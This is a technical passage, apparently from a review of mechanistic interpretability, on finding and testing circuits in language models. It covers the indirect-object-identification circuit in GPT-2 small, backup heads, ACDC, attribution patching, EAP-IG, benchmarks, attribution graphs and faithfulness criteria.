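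Components often oppose each other even when nothing is ablated. In *LLM Layers Immediately Correct Each Other*, Patrawala, Feng and colleagues (2026) compared what successive layers add to the residual stream. In five of seven model families, each layer partly cancelled what the previous layer had added, most clearly in the first two thirds of the model. When they removed a layer's contribution from the next layer's input, the cancellation weakened, and sometimes the next layer instead added back some of what was missing. GPT-2 doesn't show this pattern between layers, so the pattern can't explain the IOI result.

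### Redundant copies

Some heads can perform the same function as others. Rushing and Nanda report that the IOI backup heads move names on other kinds of text. The backups also do so in the IOI task if they receive the residual stream that the name movers normally read.

Rushing and Nanda speculate that many layers work by improving a running guess, which they call the iterative inference hypothesis. Under this hypothesis, several heads could do a given job, the earliest one does it, and its output signals to later heads that the job is done. If a researcher removes that head, a later head does the job instead. Other components don't seem to compensate for the removal of previous-token and induction heads, which counts against the hypothesis, though Rushing and Nanda describe this evidence as anecdotal.

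### OR and AND in numbers

Suppose a behaviour scores 3 when it works and 0 when it fails, and two heads, A and B, could support it in four ways. In the OR case, either head is enough. In the AND case, the behaviour needs both. In the additive case, each head contributes 1.5. In the fourth case, A contributes 3, and B contributes 2 if A is missing and nothing otherwise.

| Relation | Drop without A | Drop without B | Sum of single drops | Drop without both | Gain from restoring A | Gain from restoring B |
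|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OR | 0 | 0 | 0 | 3 | 3 | 3 |
| AND | 3 | 3 | 6 | 3 | 0 | 0 |
| Additive | 1.5 | 1.5 | 3 | 3 | 1.5 | 1.5 |
| Dormant backup | 1 | 0 | 1 | 3 | 3 | 0 |

The last two columns start from a run in which neither head carries the signal, and restore one head's output from the intact run.

In the AND case, knocking out either head removes the whole behaviour, so the two effects add up to twice the total. With five heads that are all necessary, the effects would add up to five times the total. A large drop therefore doesn't mean that a head is responsible for most of the behaviour, and such drops are not percentage shares.

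IOI contains both patterns. Vaidyanathan and colleagues tested 36 pairs of heads, each pairing a head that steers the name movers away from the repeated name with an earlier head that helps detect the repetition. In every pair, knocking out one head made the other matter less, as in the AND case. Among the name movers, destroying the output of head 9 in layer 9 lowered the logit difference by only 0.29, but restoring it in a contrast run raised the difference by 2.58. By size of effect, the head ranked 12th when its output was destroyed and 1st when it was restored.

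*Rethinking Circuit Completeness in Language Models* (Chen, Yang and colleagues, 2025) uses this asymmetry to sort connections. It labels a connection AND if only destroying reveals it, OR if only restoring does, and additive if both do. In the IOI task, the OR connections into a component came almost entirely from heads with the same function, while AND connections typically came from heads with different functions.

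This scheme doesn't cover B, the dormant backup in the last row. Destroying B's output has no effect, and neither does restoring it from the intact run, because B contributes nothing in that run. A researcher can detect B's role only by removing A first.

### What the checks cost and what they miss

One way to look for compensation is to compare each head's direct effect with its total effect. In GPT-2 small, a single run of the intact model gives the direct effects of all 144 heads as logit projections, and measuring the total effects takes one more run per head. A gap between the two shows that later components matter, but the lack of a gap is less informative because later changes can cancel out. Suppose a head has a direct effect of 2, and removing it reduces a later head's contribution by 1 and increases a backup's contribution by 1. The total effect is also 2, so the comparison doesn't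 reveal the backup's compensation.

Researchers can limit compensation by freezing later components. They save every activation from the intact run, knock out a component, and hold chosen later components at their saved outputs. This takes little compute and shows which components compensate. Gong and colleagues removed the name movers and froze the eight backups, which lowered the logit difference by a further 0.57. But freezing also blocks ordinary communication between components, which is why previous-token heads look unimportant under pattern-preserving ablation. The frozen outputs may also be inconsistent with the altered residual stream. Rushing and Nanda suggest freezing layer normalisation during a knockout and avoiding zero ablation, because zeros change the norm of the residual stream most.

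Researchers can ablate heads in groups to account for compensation. GPT-2 small has too many groups to test them all, with 10,296 pairs of heads and 487,344 trios, but a researcher can start with heads that seem to do the same job. Gong and colleagues' method, conditional co-ablation, removes a chosen set of heads and then ranks every other head by how much its own knockout effect grows. With the three name movers removed, this takes 284 evaluations, two for each of the 141 remaining heads plus two shared ones. A documented backup outranked a randomly chosen other head 94% of the time, compared with 60% when heads were ranked by ordinary single knockouts.

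The method depends on choosing the right set to remove first. When Gong and colleagues removed other trios that did similar damage, the figure fell to about 40%, slightly worse than chance. The results are also much weaker for components other than the known backups. The ranking agreed with measured repair in 11 of 12 tests, but the average correlation was only 0.12.

Vaidyanathan and colleagues found that knocking out the 26 heads of the published IOI circuit lowered the logit difference by 4.75, while knocking out all 144 heads lowered it by only 3.68. The other 118 heads raised the logit difference by 1.44 with the circuit intact but lowered it by 1.08 with the circuit knocked out.

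Restoring components as well as knocking them out roughly doubles the number of runs, and the result depends on the contrast prompt. When the contrast prompt used three unrelated names, Vaidyanathan and colleagues found a correlation of 0.51 between the restoration and knockout rankings of GPT-2 small's heads. When it only swapped the names, the correlation was 0.92. That agreement is less reassuring than it looks, because the swapped prompt still repeats a name, and all four induction heads dropped out of the top 26.

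## Assembling a circuit, by hand and automatically

Removing heads can show which ones matter, but a circuit also includes the connections between them. Wang and colleagues found these connections for the IOI task by starting at the logits and working backwards, one group of heads at a time.

### Tracing the IOI circuit backwards

They used path patching at every step, with contrast prompts containing three unrelated names. They averaged the change in logit difference over more than 200 pairs of prompts. The heads found in one step became the receivers in the next.

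The first receiver was the end of the residual stream at the final "to", so this step measured each head's direct effect on the logits. Patching heads 9.6, 9.9 and 10.0 (layer number first, then head number, both counted from zero) lowered the logit difference most. These heads are the name movers. Patching 10.7 and 11.10, the negative name movers, raised it.

A head that copies whatever it attends to gives the right answer only if it attends to "Mary", so Wang and colleagues next looked for heads that affect the name movers' attention. They expected the keys at "Mary" to hold little useful information, since the name comes early in the sentence, before "John" has repeated, so they focused on the query at the final "to". They patched each earlier head's path into the name movers' queries, and four heads (7.3, 7.9, 8.6 and 8.10) lowered the logit difference when patched. Patching all four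 at once moved the name movers' attention from "Mary" towards the first "John". The team concluded that these heads steer attention away from the repeated name and called them S-inhibition heads, with S for "subject".

As the earlier contrast prompts showed, the S-inhibition heads carry information about where the repeated name first appeared and, to a lesser degree, which name it was. Wang and colleagues combined the two kinds of change in six ways and fitted a formula to the results:

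logit difference ≈ 2.31 × position + 0.99 × name

"Position" is 1 if the heads carry the original position and −1 if they carry the other name's position. "Name" is 1 for the original repeated name, 0 for a random name, and −1 for the other name. The average error was 7% of the normal logit difference. Adding words at the start of the prompt had almost no effect, so the position signal probably encodes the distance between the two occurrences of "John" rather than a place in the sentence.

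The S-inhibition heads put an average attention weight of 0.51 on the second "John" and don't attend to the first, so some earlier head must have already brought the first one's position to the second. The team looked for it by patching paths from heads at the second "John" into the S-inhibition heads' values, and found four heads that mattered. Heads 0.1 and 3.0 attend from the second "John" to the first, so the team called them duplicate-token heads. Heads 5.5 and 6.9 attend to "went", the token after the first "John", as induction heads would. Each pair kept its attention pattern on repeated random tokens. Patching paths into the S-inhibition heads' keys added three heads with more diffuse attention (0.10, 5.8 and 5.9), and patching paths into their queries added none.

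To check that the duplicate-token and induction heads supply the position, Wang and colleagues replaced the heads' outputs with those from sentences where the position was different. The resulting drop in logit difference was at least 88% as large as when they did the same to the S-inhibition heads. Changing the name but not the position had less than 8% of that effect. The S-inhibition heads may get the name directly from the residual stream at the second "John".

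Induction heads normally depend on previous-token heads, so the last step was to patch paths into the induction heads' keys at "went". Heads 2.2 and 4.11 had the largest effects, and both attend mainly to the previous token.

The finished circuit has 26 heads in seven classes:

| Class | Heads | Where they act | What they do |
|---|---|---|---|
| Previous-token | 2.2, 4.11 | "went" | record that "John" came just before |
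| Duplicate-token | 0.1, 0.10, 3.0 | second "John" | attend to the first "John" |
| Induction | 5.5, 5.8, 5.9, 6.9 | second "John" | attend to "went" |
| S-inhibition | 7.3, 7.9, 8.6, 8.10 | final "to" | steer the name movers away from "John" |
| Name mover | 9.6, 9.9, 10.0 | final "to" | attend to "Mary" and raise its logit |
| Negative name mover | 10.7, 11.10 | final "to" | attend to "Mary" and lower its logit |
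| Backup name mover | 9.0, 9.7, 10.1, 10.2, 10.6, 10.10, 11.2, 11.9 | final "to" | write names when the name movers are missing |

For the backups, the team kept heads with an effect above 2% after the name movers were gone, a cutoff they call arbitrary.

The circuit leaves out the MLP layers, although the model can't do the task without them. Knocking out the first MLP layer reverses the sign of the logit difference. Knocking out any one of the later layers has little effect, but knocking out all of them lowers the logit difference to −1.1. Path patching lets signals pass through MLP layers on their way between heads, so a connection in the circuit may include MLP computation that nobody has described. Wang and colleagues also couldn't explain why the S-inhibition heads attend to the second "John". They didn't check the duplicate-token heads' weights for lack of time.

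### Automatic search by removal

Tracing a circuit by hand requires a person to choose every receiver. Conmy, Mavor-Parker and colleagues (2023), in *Towards Automated Circuit Discovery for Mechanistic Interpretability*, automated this search with an algorithm called ACDC (Automatic Circuit DisCovery). A researcher supplies the prompts, matching contrast prompts and a threshold τ. The model becomes a graph of attention heads and MLP layers, with about 32,000 connections in GPT-2 small because a head's queries, keys and values count as separate inputs. The algorithm then runs as follows:

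1. Start with the whole graph and order the components from the output back to the input.
2. Take the next component and one of the connections into it.
3. Replace what that connection carries with its value on the contrast prompt. Keep all earlier removals in place.
4. Measure the KL divergence between the full model's output and the output of the reduced graph.
5. If the divergence has risen by less than τ, remove the connection permanently. Otherwise restore it.
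6. Repeat for every connection into the component, then move to the next component.

Because each removal is permanent, ACDC handles redundancy differently from single knockouts. Suppose either of two connections is enough for a behaviour. Removing the first leaves the behaviour intact, so ACDC deletes it, and the second then becomes essential. The final circuit contains one of the two, and the order of testing determines which. Conmy and colleagues found a case where the order changed the result. The threshold limits the damage from each removal but not the total, so many small losses can add up.

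One test used prompts such as "The war lasted from 1517 to 15", which GPT-2 small completes with a number above 17. ACDC kept 68 connections, all of which researchers had previously found by hand, and recovered all five types of component in the known circuit. For IOI, Conmy and colleagues report that ACDC missed the negative name movers when it used logit difference, and found them with KL divergence only when the threshold was very small. *Mechanistic Interpretability for Neural Networks*, a 2026 review, therefore overstates the IOI result when it says that ACDC rediscovered complete circuits for both tasks.

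They also warn that the results depend heavily on the threshold, the score and the contrast prompts. Comparing them with hand-made circuits is also an imperfect test. The IOI circuit has 1,041 connections when written as a graph of this kind, and the people who found it may have included unnecessary connections and missed important ones.

### Estimating every connection at once

ACDC runs the model once for each connection it tests. Attribution patching avoids this by using the gradient, which measures how fast the score changes as an activation changes. The estimate for one activation is

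change in score ≈ (a_corrupt − a_clean) · ∂score/∂a

where a_clean is the activation on the original prompt, a_corrupt is the activation on the contrast prompt, and the gradient comes from the run on the original prompt. This is the first-order Taylor approximation, which treats the score as a straight line.

Syed, Rager and Conmy (2023), in *Attribution Patching Outperforms Automated Circuit Discovery*, applied the formula to connections. For a connection from head A to head B, a researcher takes the dot product of the difference in A's output between the two prompts and the gradient at B's input. Two forward passes give all the differences and one backward pass gives all the gradients, so three passes cover all 32,000 connections.

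A hypothetical attention head illustrates when this works. Let z be the gap between the head's attention scores for "Mary" and "John". The attention weight on "Mary" is then 1/(1 + e^(−z)), and we assume the head adds four times that weight to the logit difference.

| z on the original prompt | z on the contrast prompt | True change | Attribution patching | Integrated gradients, 5 steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
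| 1 | 0 | −0.92 | −0.79 | −0.90 |
| 6 | −2 | −3.51 | −0.08 | −3.11 |

In the first row, the gradient is 0.79 and z falls by 1, so the estimate is −0.79, which is close to the actual effect. In the second row, the head puts 99.8% of its attention on "Mary". The gradient there is only about 0.01, so the estimate misses almost the whole effect.

In *AtP*, Kramár, Lieberum and colleagues (2024) found this failure in real models, where it made the estimates miss important queries and keys. They fix it by recomputing the softmax exactly and using the linear approximation only for what follows. They also found that estimates can fail when a component's direct and indirect effects nearly cancel. If the direct effect is 2 and the indirect effect is −1.8, the total is 0.2. Overestimating the indirect effect by 10% reduces the estimated total to 0.02, and the component drops down the ranking. To prevent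 this, they block the gradient through one layer at a time and average the sizes of the resulting estimates, which takes one backward pass per layer. They recommend using the estimates only to choose candidates, then measuring the effects of the top ones by actually patching them. Without the estimates, even patching each neuron activation once can be impractical, since a 1,024-token prompt in the 70-billion-parameter Chinchilla model involves 2.7 billion of them.

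Attribution patching can succeed at finding circuits even when its estimates are poor. In a four-layer model, Syed and colleagues found only a weak relation between estimated and true effects (R² = 0.27). Yet the method matched hand-made circuits better than ACDC did on two of three tasks. When they ran ACDC on the connections that attribution patching had kept, the results were better than with attribution patching alone.

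However, a circuit that matches a known one may still not work. *Have Faith in Faithfulness* (Hanna, Pezzelle and Belinkov, 2024) tested whether circuits found by attribution patching could perform the task with everything else replaced. On subject–verb agreement in GPT-2 small, the circuits of 100 and 200 connections failed because so many of their heads had no inputs that removing the disconnected parts left nothing. Attribution patching had underestimated the importance of the connection from the token embeddings to the first MLP layer, which the circuit needed.

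Their remedy, EAP-IG (edge attribution patching with integrated gradients), averages the gradient over several points between the contrast prompt and the original. They blend the two prompts' token embeddings in five steps, run the model on each blend, and average the gradients:

change in score ≈ (a_corrupt − a_clean) · average of ∂score/∂a over the blends

The last column of the invented example does this for z directly. Some blends fall where the curve is steep, so the average gradient reflects the drop that the original method missed. Blending also makes KL divergence usable. On the original prompt, the model's divergence from itself is zero, its minimum, so the gradient there is also zero.

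EAP-IG's circuits were at least as faithful as those of ordinary attribution patching on every task, and much more faithful on subject–verb agreement. But on IOI, scored by logit difference, circuits from both gradient methods levelled off at about 60% of the model's performance, while circuits built from true patching effects quickly recovered over 80%. Hanna and colleagues found that EAP-IG's estimates were not consistently closer to the true effects than those of ordinary attribution patching, so its advantage seems to come from ranking the few most important connections better.

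### The benchmark and its leaderboard

Mueller and colleagues built MIB partly because papers tested their circuits in incompatible ways. MIB asks each method for circuits of many sizes, from 0.1% of the model's connections upwards. For each circuit C, it computes

f(C) = (m(C) − m(nothing)) / (m(full model) − m(nothing))

where m is the logit difference and "nothing" means that every component has its contrast-prompt activation. A value of 1 means that the circuit favours the right answer exactly as strongly as the full model does. The benchmark then plots f against circuit size and takes two scores from the curve. CPR (circuit performance ratio) is the area under it, and higher is better. CMD (circuit-model distance) is the area between the curve and 1, so 0 is best.

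When the benchmark appeared in April 2025, the version of EAP-IG described above had the best average on both scores. Methods that use gradient descent to learn which connections to remove came close on CMD but needed more memory. True patching of every connection did best on IOI in GPT-2 small (CMD 0.02), but scored 0.49 on IOI in Qwen-2.5, where random circuits scored 0.72. Mueller and colleagues suggest that the Qwen-2.5 result was weak because they used too few examples, which they attribute to the method being slow. The method also tests each connection separately, so it may not predict what happens when thousands are removed together.

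A competition later that year improved on these results, as Arad, Belinkov and colleagues (2025), in *Findings of the BlackboxNLP 2025 Shared Task*, report. One team averaged the scores from four methods. Another resampled the data, discarded connections whose estimated effect kept changing sign, and then chose the best set jointly instead of one connection at a time. On prompts that the competitors had not seen, the standings in November 2025 included:

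| Method | CMD, IOI, GPT-2 small | CMD, multiple choice, Llama-3.1 8B | CPR, IOI, GPT-2 small | CPR, IOI, Qwen-2.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Attribution patching | 0.03 | 0.09 | 1.20 | 0.26 |
| EAP-IG | 0.03 | 0.14 | 1.85 | 1.63 |
| Average of four methods | 0.03 | not submitted | 2.43 | 1.88 |
| Stable connections, chosen jointly | 0.02 | 0.45 | 1.89 | 1.71 |

Averaging methods gave the highest CPR, but the team that did this submitted results only for the two smallest models. Selecting stable connections generally gave strong CMD scores but did badly on multiple-choice questions in Llama. Arad and colleagues kept the leaderboard open for new entries.

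Different circuits do well on the two scores. A CPR of 2.43 means that the circuits favoured the right answer, on average, well over twice as strongly as the full model does, because they leave out components such as the negative name movers. CPR may be useful for finding what helps a behaviour, but CMD is better suited to explaining what the model does. Both scores also use contrast prompts to replace everything outside the circuit, which gives an advantage to search methods that use the same replacement.

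### Graphs of learned features

The circuits described so far consist of whole attention heads and MLP layers, each of which may have several functions. In *Sparse Feature Circuits*, Marks, Rager and colleagues (2024) used learned features instead. They trained sparse autoencoders on the outputs of attention layers and MLP layers and on the residual stream, then estimated each feature's effect with integrated gradients. They included each autoencoder's reconstruction error as a separate node, so the graph shows where that error matters. They computed gradients at blends of internal activations instead of blended prompts, which makes the method slower in deep models. Hanna and colleagues found that this method performs about as well as their own.

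Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues at Anthropic took the replacement further in *Circuit Tracing* (2025). They trained a cross-layer transcoder, whose features read the residual stream at one layer and contribute to the MLP outputs of that layer and all later ones. They then built a separate attribution graph for each prompt. To do this, they substituted the features for the MLP layers, added error terms so that the output matched the original model's exactly, and held the attention patterns and normalisation divisors at their original values. This makes a feature's input a plain sum of contributions from earlier features, the token embeddings and the error terms, so the size of each contribution can be calculated directly.

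A companion paper by Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues, *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, applied this to Claude 3.5 Haiku. For a prompt about the capital of the state containing Dallas, the graph had a route from "Dallas" features to "Texas" features. The "Texas" features and features for "capital" together promoted a group of features that raise the logit of "Austin". The graph also had a more direct route from "Dallas" to "Austin". To test the "Texas" step, the team suppressed the "Texas" features and inserted "California" features from a similar prompt about Oakland. The model then answered "Sacramento". This is good evidence that the model looks up the state as an intermediate step, because a model that had only memorised the pair of cities would not have used the inserted state. The "Texas" neurons that Arora and colleagues suppressed in Llama 3.1 played a similar role.

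Because the attention patterns are held fixed, the graph doesn't show how the model computes them. On an IOI prompt, such a graph would show the name movers copying "Mary", but not the S-inhibition heads that make them attend to it. Anthropic researchers later extended the method to attention scores. The first graphs were also hard to use, and the team reported that they gave satisfying insight for about a quarter of the prompts it tried.

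### Search with guarantees

Every method above tests a circuit on a sample of prompts, so the circuit may still fail on other prompts. *Formal Mechanistic Interpretability* (Hadad, Katz and Bassan, February 2026) uses neural network verification to rule out such failures for a whole range of inputs. A verifier is a program that computes bounds on a network's output for every input in a given region. The model and the circuit receive the same input, and the verifier checks whether any input in the region makes their outputs differ by more than a set tolerance. A second check fixes the input and varies the replacement activations over every value the model could produce for inputs in a region. This addresses the concern that a circuit works only when the replacement values are zeros, or only when they are means.

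They also show that a circuit can be "minimal" in several senses. Take two input bits, x₁ and x₂, and six parts that compute

x₂, x₁, x₁, x₁ XOR x₂, x₁ XOR x₂, 0

The network combines all six by XOR. Equal pairs cancel, so its output is x₂, and each of these circuits gives the same output:

| Parts kept | In what sense it is minimal |
|---|---|
| 1, 2, 3, 4, 5 | Removing part 1 breaks it, though it contains superfluous parts. |
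| 1, 2, 3 | Removing any one part breaks it, but removing 2 and 3 together does not. |
| 2, 4 | Removing any part or set of parts breaks it, but a smaller circuit exists. |
| 1 | No smaller circuit exists. |

A search that removes one part at a time may reach only the second row. Hadad and colleagues prove that it reaches at least the third if adding parts to a working circuit never breaks it. Ordinary scores may not have this property. For example, adding a negative name mover to the IOI circuit lowers the logit difference. The property does hold for certain combinations of the two verified checks, provided the region for the replacement activations includes the region for the inputs.

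They tested the search on small image classifiers. On CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs, the ordinary search took 0.23 seconds and found circuits of 16 convolutional filters on average, but only 46.5% of these circuits stayed within the tolerance over the whole region. The verified search took about 50 minutes per circuit and found circuits averaging 19 filters, all of which stayed within the tolerance. Verification doesn't yet scale to large language models. Text would also raise a problem that images don't, because most points in a continuous region around a token's embedding correspond to no token.

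### Cost, size and the work left for people

In *MechRL*, Khadka (2026) compared two of the standard methods on GPT-2 small with a policy trained by reinforcement learning to remove connections. After training on 12 behaviours, the policy could search for circuits for new ones. For each method, the table gives the number of connections in the circuit, with the number of forward passes in brackets. The aim was a faithfulness of at least 0.9, where 1 means the circuit has the same output distribution as the full model.

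| Behaviour | ACDC | EAP-IG | Trained policy |
|---|---|---|---|
| IOI | 211 (11,918) | 1,000 | 1,123 (2,528) |
| Number above the start year | 84 (4,383) | 100 | 464 (2,529) |
| Subject–verb agreement | 163 (6,590) | 700 | 440 (2,539) |

EAP-IG needs only a few passes to score the connections and none to select them. ACDC found the smallest circuit in all three cases, and a smaller one than the policy in nine of the ten behaviours tested. But it did not succeed on country capitals, where its faithfulness never exceeded 0.72. The policy needs more passes than the table shows. Training took about 600,000, and adapting it to each new behaviour, such as subject–verb agreement, took another 40,000. Khadka claims only that a search procedure can carry over from one behaviour to another, not that the policy saves compute.

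The approaches differ more in what they leave for people to do:

| Approach | Compute | Size of result | Work left for people |
|---|---|---|---|
| Path patching by hand | one sweep over the heads per step | 26 heads for IOI | choosing each step, designing tests for each head |
| ACDC | thousands of runs | tens to hundreds of connections | setting the threshold, explaining every component |
| EAP-IG | a few runs | about a hundred to thousands of connections | choosing the size, explaining every component |
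| Attribution graphs | few runs per prompt, after costly training | a graph of features for one prompt | grouping and labelling features, testing them |
| Verified search | minutes to over an hour per circuit | 5 to 66 units in small image models | explaining every unit |

For a new behaviour in a large model, it makes sense to score all the connections with EAP-IG, patch the highest-scoring ones to measure their actual effects, and then run ACDC on what remains if the circuit needs to be small. This produces a subgraph in hours but doesn't explain what it computes. Wang and colleagues' method is slower partly because it develops that explanation along the way. They could look for the S-inhibition heads only because they had already worked out that the name movers copy what they attend to.

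Attribution graphs give people more to start from, because many features come with readable descriptions. But Anthropic estimated in 2025 that understanding one graph took a few hours, even for prompts of tens of words. Language models may take over some of this work. *Can Language Model Agents be Helpful Circuit Explainers in Mechanistic Interpretability?* (2026) notes that tools increasingly automate finding circuits, but explaining them still largely requires people. It introduces what it calls the first benchmark for agents that explain circuits. The benchmark uses models trained to contain a known circuit, so researchers can check an agent's explanation against the right answer.

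## Testing whether the circuit is right

A search algorithm returns a set of connections even if the model has no tidy circuit for the behaviour, so researchers test the result. A circuit can reproduce the behaviour when everything else is overwritten and still leave out half of the components the model uses.

### Three criteria

Wang and colleagues proposed three criteria to catch such cases. Let F(C) be the average logit difference when a researcher keeps only the circuit C and replaces all other activations, and let F(M) be the average logit difference of the full model M. C ∖ K means the circuit without the components in K.

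A circuit is faithful if it performs the task about as well as the full model, which makes this gap small:

|F(M) − F(C)|

It is complete if the circuit and the model also respond alike to damage. For every subset K of the circuit, removing K from both should leave a small incompleteness score:

|F(C ∖ K) − F(M ∖ K)|

It is minimal if every component v matters in at least one situation. For each v, some K should give a large minimality score:

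|F(C ∖ (K ∪ {v})) − F(C ∖ K)|

Redundancy is what makes faithfulness too weak on its own. Wang and colleagues imagine a model with two identical sub-circuits, C₁ and C₂, that run in parallel, where either is enough. Suppose the behaviour scores 3 when it works and 0 when it fails. The last column below uses the best K for each component and gives the lowest result:

| Proposed circuit | Faithfulness gap | Largest incompleteness score | Lowest minimality score |
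|---|---|---|---|
| C₁ | 0 | 3 | 3 |
| C₁ and C₂ | 0 | 0 | 3 |
| C₁, C₂ and an unused head | 0 | 0 | 0 |

All three proposals are perfectly faithful. But if a researcher removes C₁ from both the top-row circuit and the model, the circuit is empty and scores 0, while the model still has C₂ and scores 3. Anyone who believed that C₁ was the whole mechanism would wrongly expect the behaviour to disappear.

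In the middle row, removing a single component of C₁ changes nothing, because C₂ still works. That component counts as necessary only because the definition lets the researcher remove C₂ first. Removing the unused head in the bottom row changes nothing, no matter which other components are missing.

Many later papers use a cheaper test of completeness. They remove the whole circuit from the model and check that the behaviour disappears, which is the case K = C in the definition above. Arora and colleagues score the result on the same kind of scale as MIB's faithfulness score f(C), with ∅ for the empty circuit:

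completeness = ( F(M ∖ C) − F(∅) ) / ( F(M) − F(∅) )

A perfect circuit scores 1 on faithfulness and 0 on completeness. A small circuit can score well on either measure and still lack a part, as Chen and colleagues show with a toy model whose output is (A₁ and A₂) + (A₃ or A₄). The smallest circuit that reproduces the output has A₁, A₂ and one of the other two. The smallest circuit whose removal destroys the output has A₃, A₄ and one of the first two. Each leaves out one of the four parts, and a search that rewards small circuits will tend to do the same.

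The removal test is also easy to pass, since deleting one indispensable connection can break the model. *Query Circuits* (2025) compared circuits found by several search methods on exam questions from the MMLU benchmark. The circuits differed clearly in faithfulness, but removing any of them left the model scoring close to random, so the removal test does little to show which circuit is better.

### How the IOI circuit scored

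The IOI circuit's average logit difference was 0.46 below the full model's 3.56, so it kept 87% of it. A full test of completeness would have meant trying every subset of the circuit's 26 heads, about 67 million in all, so Wang and colleagues tested only a sample. They drew some subsets at random, removed whole classes of heads such as the name movers, and ran a greedy search that added heads to a subset one at a time to make the incompleteness score as large as possible.

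The random subsets and the classes gave small scores, which suggested that the circuit was complete. But the greedy search found subsets that scored up to 3.09. When the highest-scoring subset is removed, the circuit and the model differ by almost as much as the model's entire preference for the right name (3.56). Most of the subsets found by the greedy search mix heads from several classes, and the team had no interpretation for them.

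The team also built a simpler circuit from 13 of the 26 heads, leaving out the backups, the negative name movers and the heads with diffuse attention. Its faithfulness gap was only 0.1, so judged by faithfulness alone it was better than the full circuit. Random and class-wise removals revealed its weakness, since the model did much better than the 13-head circuit after them. The greedy search produced similarly large scores for both circuits. Its result is good evidence that the 26-head circuit lacks something, but it can't be used to rank the two circuits. Because the search looks for the worst case, it also doesn't measure how much is missing on average.

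In the minimality test, every head changed the logit difference by at least 1% of the model's total for some choice of K. The backup heads contributed least. This is a low threshold, especially since the team could choose a different K for each head, but it rules out heads that do nothing.

*Hypothesis Testing the Circuit Hypothesis in LLMs* (Shi, Beltran-Velez and colleagues, 2024) turned criteria like these into statistical tests and applied them to six circuits. A circuit for completing Python documentation passed the minimality test, but removing 20% of the connections from two of the circuits had little effect on how well they approximated the model.

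### Re-measuring the 87%

Miller and colleagues tested Wang and colleagues' circuit in several ways. Its score rose when they cut connections instead of replacing whole heads, averaged the replacement activations over more prompts, or calculated a percentage for each prompt and then averaged the percentages. The score fell when they ignored the circuit's token positions. It also fell when they used resampled activations, though not significantly when they cut connections.

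Some combinations gave scores above 100%. Miller and colleagues argue that such scores would have made the original team less confident and might have led it to include different connections. They advise testing connections if the circuit consists of connections, and testing specific positions if the circuit specifies positions. The other choices often have no single right answer.

The scores also varied greatly between prompts. The middle half of the prompts covered a range of up to 50 percentage points, and a few extreme prompts reached tens of thousands of per cent. Dividing by a logit difference close to zero can even turn the average negative, as three invented prompts show:

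| Prompt | Full model | Circuit | Recovered |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 5.0 | 4.0 | 80% |
| B | 4.0 | 3.4 | 85% |
| C | 0.2 | 1.0 | 500% |

Averaging the logit differences before dividing gives 2.8 / 3.07, or 91%, while averaging each prompt's percentage gives 222%. Suppose the full model's logit difference on prompt C were 0.4 lower, at −0.2, so that it slightly favoured the wrong name. The first method would then give 95% and the second −112%. The median percentage would fall only from 85% to 80%.

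Researchers still use both orders of averaging and dividing. Arora and colleagues divide one average by another. *Where Animacy Lives in Large Language Models* (2026), a study of how models represent whether something is alive, averages the ratios for individual pairs of prompts and accepts the smallest circuit that reaches 85%. Its denominator is the gap between the original and contrast prompts. This gap is less likely to be near zero than a single logit difference, but it can still be near zero for pairs that the model barely distinguishes.

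The score of a fully ablated model can also depend on the ablation method. Miller and colleagues tested a circuit that Pythia 2.8B uses to recall whether an athlete plays football, baseball or basketball. When they set every component to its average activation, the model was right about a third of the time, which is chance level. When they used activations from a contrast prompt instead, it was never right, because that prompt always named an athlete from another sport. The circuit also scored 0% with the contrast prompt, which matches the fully ablated model's score in that test but would be below its score with averages. The low score doesn't refute the original study, which had only tried to locate where the model recalls the sport.

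### Causal scrubbing

A circuit can pass all of these tests without anyone knowing what its parts compute. *Causal scrubbing*, developed at Redwood Research, tests an explanation of what they compute. If the explanation is right, certain inputs should be interchangeable for a given component. For example, if a neuron only detects whether a number is even, replacing its activation on 8 with its activation on 14 should not change the output. If a component is irrelevant under the explanation, its activation can come from any input. The researcher makes all the permitted swaps at once and checks whether the model's behaviour stays the same.

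The team tried this on the standard account of induction heads, in a two-layer model with eight heads per layer and no MLP layers. On tokens where copying from earlier text is especially helpful, the model's loss was 0.160. When the two induction heads received a different text, the loss rose to 0.213. The score is the share of this 0.053 increase that disappears when the heads receive only the information they use according to the explanation.

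The team tested the account's routes into the values, queries and keys separately and then all together, and refined the account when it failed:

| Account | Values | Queries | Keys | All together |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Textbook | 90% | 51% | 79% | 35% |
| Other first-layer heads also contribute, with attention patterns from an unrelated text | 97% | 76% | 86% | 62% |
| Queries and keys also draw on the last three tokens | 97% | 87% | 91% | 76% |
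| Heads that attend to copies of the current token count, for queries, as attending to the current token itself | 97% | 97% | 91% | 86% |

The textbook account does fairly well when its parts are tested separately but poorly when they are tested together. Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues later found the same pattern using path patching. The refinements close most of the gap.

Another version scored 91% by letting several first-layer heads run normally, but the team was less satisfied with it because it explains less of what those heads do. At the extreme, an explanation in which everything is relevant permits no swaps and scores 100%, so readers can interpret a score only if they know how specific the explanation is. The full method, like tests of single paths, is impractical in deep models.

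### Readable circuits that the model may not use

The method used to find a circuit may produce a readable one that doesn't reflect how the model works. The clearest recent dispute over this concerns OpenAI's models with sparse weights. In *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits*, Gao, Rajaram and colleagues (2025) trained such models on Python code, with as few as one weight in a thousand non-zero. For each of 20 simple tasks, they used gradient descent to choose which nodes to keep and set all the others to their average over the training data. The circuits were about 16 times smaller than those of ordinary models with similar loss. One circuit uses 12 nodes and 9 connections to close a string with the right kind of quotation mark. The circuits passed both standard tests, since they were sufficient for the tasks and removing them severely damaged performance.

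Drori (2026), in *Weight-Sparse Circuits May Be Interpretable Yet Unfaithful*, reproduced most of the findings on small models trained on children's stories, then looked for signs that the search had invented its circuits. In one test, the model had to continue a sentence with "when" after a female name and "is" after a male name, which makes no sense as English. The search found a circuit of about 30 nodes that did this with over 95% accuracy. The sensible version, choosing "she" or "he", took about 10 nodes. It is somewhat reassuring that the nonsense task needed a larger circuit, but the model had no reason to learn this rule.

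Drori also compared how the same nodes behave in the circuit and in the intact model. One attention head attends mainly to the name in the intact model but equally to every token in the circuit. The circuit still works because its remaining value nodes respond to little except names. Another node responds to female names in the circuit and to male names in the intact model. An explanation of the circuit would therefore be wrong about the model, even though the circuit gives the right answers.

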